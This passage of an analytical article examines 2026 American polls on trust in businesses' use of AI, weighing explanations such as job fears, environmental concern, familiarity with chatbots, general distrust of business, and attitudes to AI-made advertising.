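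The size of the change fits less well. In the example given for 2023, people who expected job losses were 24 points more likely to lack trust than everyone else, which would be a strong link. With a link of that strength, the 13-point rise in expected job losses among young adults would lower their trust by

0.13 × 24 ≈ 3 points

and the six-point rise among all adults would lower the national figure by about 1.4. Trust fell by ten points and four points, so even a strong link would explain only about a third of either decline.

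This calculation could understate the effect, since the jobs question does not measure worry. A 24-year-old who expected job losses in both years may have been far more anxious in the second. Marco Marabelli of Bentley described this kind of personal anxiety on the university's 2026 web page, saying that students and young professionals fear their future depends on how far companies replace people with AI.

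The fear is common. In a poll reported by Axios, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 thought AI had cost them or somebody they knew a job, although research suggests that such losses are much rarer than people think. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 has risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022, but remote work may be partly responsible. People who wrongly blame AI for a hard job market would still trust employers less.

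The jobs explanation fits the results for middle-aged adults less well. Among those aged 45 to 59, 84% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up nine points in a year and well above the figure for young adults. Yet young adults are the least likely of any age group to trust businesses' use of AI. This could still fit Marabelli's account if young people feel more exposed to job losses than workers with established careers, but Gallup did not ask respondents about their own jobs.

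Marabelli's other explanation was the environmental harm from data centers, since he thought young people cared more about such problems than older people did. The 2025 edition gives this some indirect support. Gallup found that only 19% of adults under 30 thought businesses had a positive effect on the environment, compared with 30% of those aged 60 and older. Data centers had also become a political issue by 2026. Harici noted that New York's governor backed a one-year moratorium on building them, and that members of Congress had proposed a national one in March.

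But a long-standing difference between generations can't by itself explain a sudden change. Environmental concern would explain it only if young people became more concerned that year or began to connect their concern with AI. The published results don't show whether either happened.

The results also don't show which opinion changed first. Young adults' answers on trust, harm and jobs each shifted by 10 to 13 points. Worry about jobs could have caused the other two shifts, but a general turn against AI could have produced the same results.

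### More familiarity, less trust

Gallup contrasted the rise in self-rated knowledge of AI, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, with the decline in attitudes, writing that Americans had not become "more comfortable with the technology". The contrast is weakened because the two changes cover different periods. Trust also rose between 2024 and 2026, from 23% to 27%. The figures would be clear evidence against knowledge as a source of trust only if knowledge also grew between 2025 and 2026, when trust fell.

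Data on people's use of AI fill most of this gap. Elon University surveyed adults a few days after Gallup did and found that 65% had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that the figure was 52% in early 2025. Exposure to AI therefore grew over roughly the same period in which trust fell.

Differences by age also suggest that using AI is not enough to build trust in the businesses that use it. Adults under 30 are the least trusting age group, yet NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that they were the leading users of AI in November 2025, when 73% used it at least occasionally in their personal lives and 58% did so for work.

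Using AI could still increase trust somewhat, even if other influences outweighed that effect. Most of the people in Elon's survey had generally good experiences with AI, but 51% of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using it, and 22% had felt manipulated. A person who has learned how easily a chatbot can mislead may become more suspicious of a company that uses one to deal with its customers.

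Using AI may also make people feel better informed than they are. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July and early August, found that using AI appeared to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Some of Gallup's six-point increase may therefore reflect confidence rather than knowledge. The 2026 edition shows that feeling better informed has not been enough to build trust, but better understanding still might.

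Noah Giansiracusa argued in 2023 that AI needed to become more reliable, and people now think somewhat better of its abilities. Since 2023, the share who say AI is worse than a person has fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It has hardly changed for hiring recommendations, the only one of these tasks in which a business uses AI to decide someone's livelihood.

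### Trust in business generally

Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. Gallup reported that 41% of adults trusted businesses to act in society's best interest in 2026, compared with 43% in 2025. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was 12 points lower than general trust in 2025 and 14 points lower in 2026. The gap may not have grown, since a two-point change is well within sampling error.

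At least 14% of adults trusted businesses in general but not with AI, while 59% lacked general trust. If none of that 59% trusted businesses with AI, they would make up about four-fifths of the people who lacked trust on AI. If the two opinions were unrelated, they would make up 59% of that group. In either case, most people who distrusted businesses' use of AI also doubted that businesses serve society.

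Differences between the parties fit this account. In 2025, 57% of Republicans trusted businesses to act in society's interest, compared with 39% of Democrats and 39% of independents. Republicans are also the most likely to trust businesses on AI, but even Republicans' trust on AI was 16 points lower than their general trust.

General distrust explains the change in 2026 less well. Trust in businesses to act in society's interest fell by two points, which is within the margin of error of ±3.8. The share of adults who say businesses have a positive effect on people's lives fell from 65% to 61%. That decline was as large as the one on AI, and both were barely outside their margins of error. Eight in ten said businesses had raised prices more than they needed to, in order to increase profits. This belief could have hurt businesses' reputation on other subjects too.

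The share of Americans who don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest also rose, from 69% to 74%, according to Bentley. Part of the fall in trust on AI may therefore reflect a broader loss of goodwill towards institutions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because opinions on AI's harm and its effect on jobs worsened more than opinions of business did.

### What people accept in advertising

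Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reported that 79% of adults had seen an advertisement that looked AI-made in the past 30 days. Forty-nine percent viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19% viewed it positively and 32% were neutral.

Their opinions depended on what the AI did. Three-quarters found it acceptable for businesses to use AI to help employees brainstorm or write early drafts, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos. But 62% found it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI.

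In the advertising questions, Gallup specified that businesses clearly disclosed their use of AI. Acceptance was 75% for brainstorming and at most 38% for artificial people and voices. Disclosure can't explain this difference because both uses were disclosed, so many people evidently care about what a company does with AI as well as whether it tells them. The 2024 question on transparency could not show this because it mainly ranked kinds of information. Gallup did not ask about these advertising uses without disclosure, so the results don't measure how much disclosure helps.

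Giansiracusa attributed this to people wanting advertisements to be authentic communication from one human to another. Schilke and Reimann found something similar in their experiments, where AI use seemed less legitimate in roles that people expect a person to fill. A synthetic actor replaces a person more clearly than an AI-generated list of ideas that an employee reworks, although some respondents may have been thinking of the real actor's lost income.

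Among adults under 30, 66% viewed AI-made advertisements negatively. The figure was 51% for the 30-to-44 age group, 46% for people 60 or over and 38% for those between 45 and 59. The 45-to-59 group was the least negative, even though 84% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. For many people, expecting job losses is evidently separate from objecting to what businesses do with AI.

### Other polls from 2026

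Pew also found widespread distrust in 2026, though less than Gallup did. In its survey of 5,119 adults, 59% distrusted companies on AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 14 points below the 73% with little or no trust in Gallup's survey. Pew's 2023 trust question allowed people to say they were unsure. If the 2026 question did too, some people who might have chosen "not much" from Gallup's four answers could have said they were unsure instead.

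Morning Consult's question, about how much people trust various groups to use AI responsibly, is closer to Gallup's. Laughlin reported net scores, the share who trust a group minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18. Gallup's figures give businesses a net score of −46 (27 minus 73). If every Morning Consult respondent had taken a side, a score of −14 would mean that 43% trusted AI companies, far above Gallup's 27% for businesses.

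Neutral answers may explain this, because they pull a net score towards zero. The two pollsters' samples may also differ in how comfortable people are with technology. The choice of companies is an unlikely explanation, because Americans tend to think worse of technology leaders than of business in general. Morning Consult found that respondents had positive net trust only in themselves, their families and their friends, so distrust over AI extends well beyond business.

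Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup's figure for harm rose from 31% to 39%. Gallup's percentages are much lower, but about half of its respondents choose "equal amounts," an answer Quinnipiac did not offer. The similar increases make it more likely that Gallup detected a real change in opinion between the two springs.

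Some autumn polls were more favorable. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates companies, had the Harris Poll survey 1,010 adults online from September 30 to October 2. Respondents were positive about AI's effect today and, to a lesser degree, its future effect. But they rated AI's impact on themselves and on groups such as workers, customers and shareholders, not their trust in businesses. Someone who saves an hour a week with a chatbot can think AI's effect is good and still expect an employer to misuse it.

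Sampling may also contribute. Harris reported a "Bayesian credible interval" of ±3.6 points instead of a margin of error. Pollsters commonly use this measure for nonrandom online samples, and it depends on assumptions about how well the sample represents the public. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than the people Gallup recruits by phone and mail.

Gallup finished its interviews on May 11, before the AI security incidents of that summer and autumn, so its 27% figure does not reflect any reaction to them. Trust has not necessarily fallen further since, because opinion of AI has moved in both directions. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a survey from October 1 to 5, 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, an improvement from 42% and 51% a month earlier. Confidence in the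 people who run technology companies was still low in Pew's November survey.
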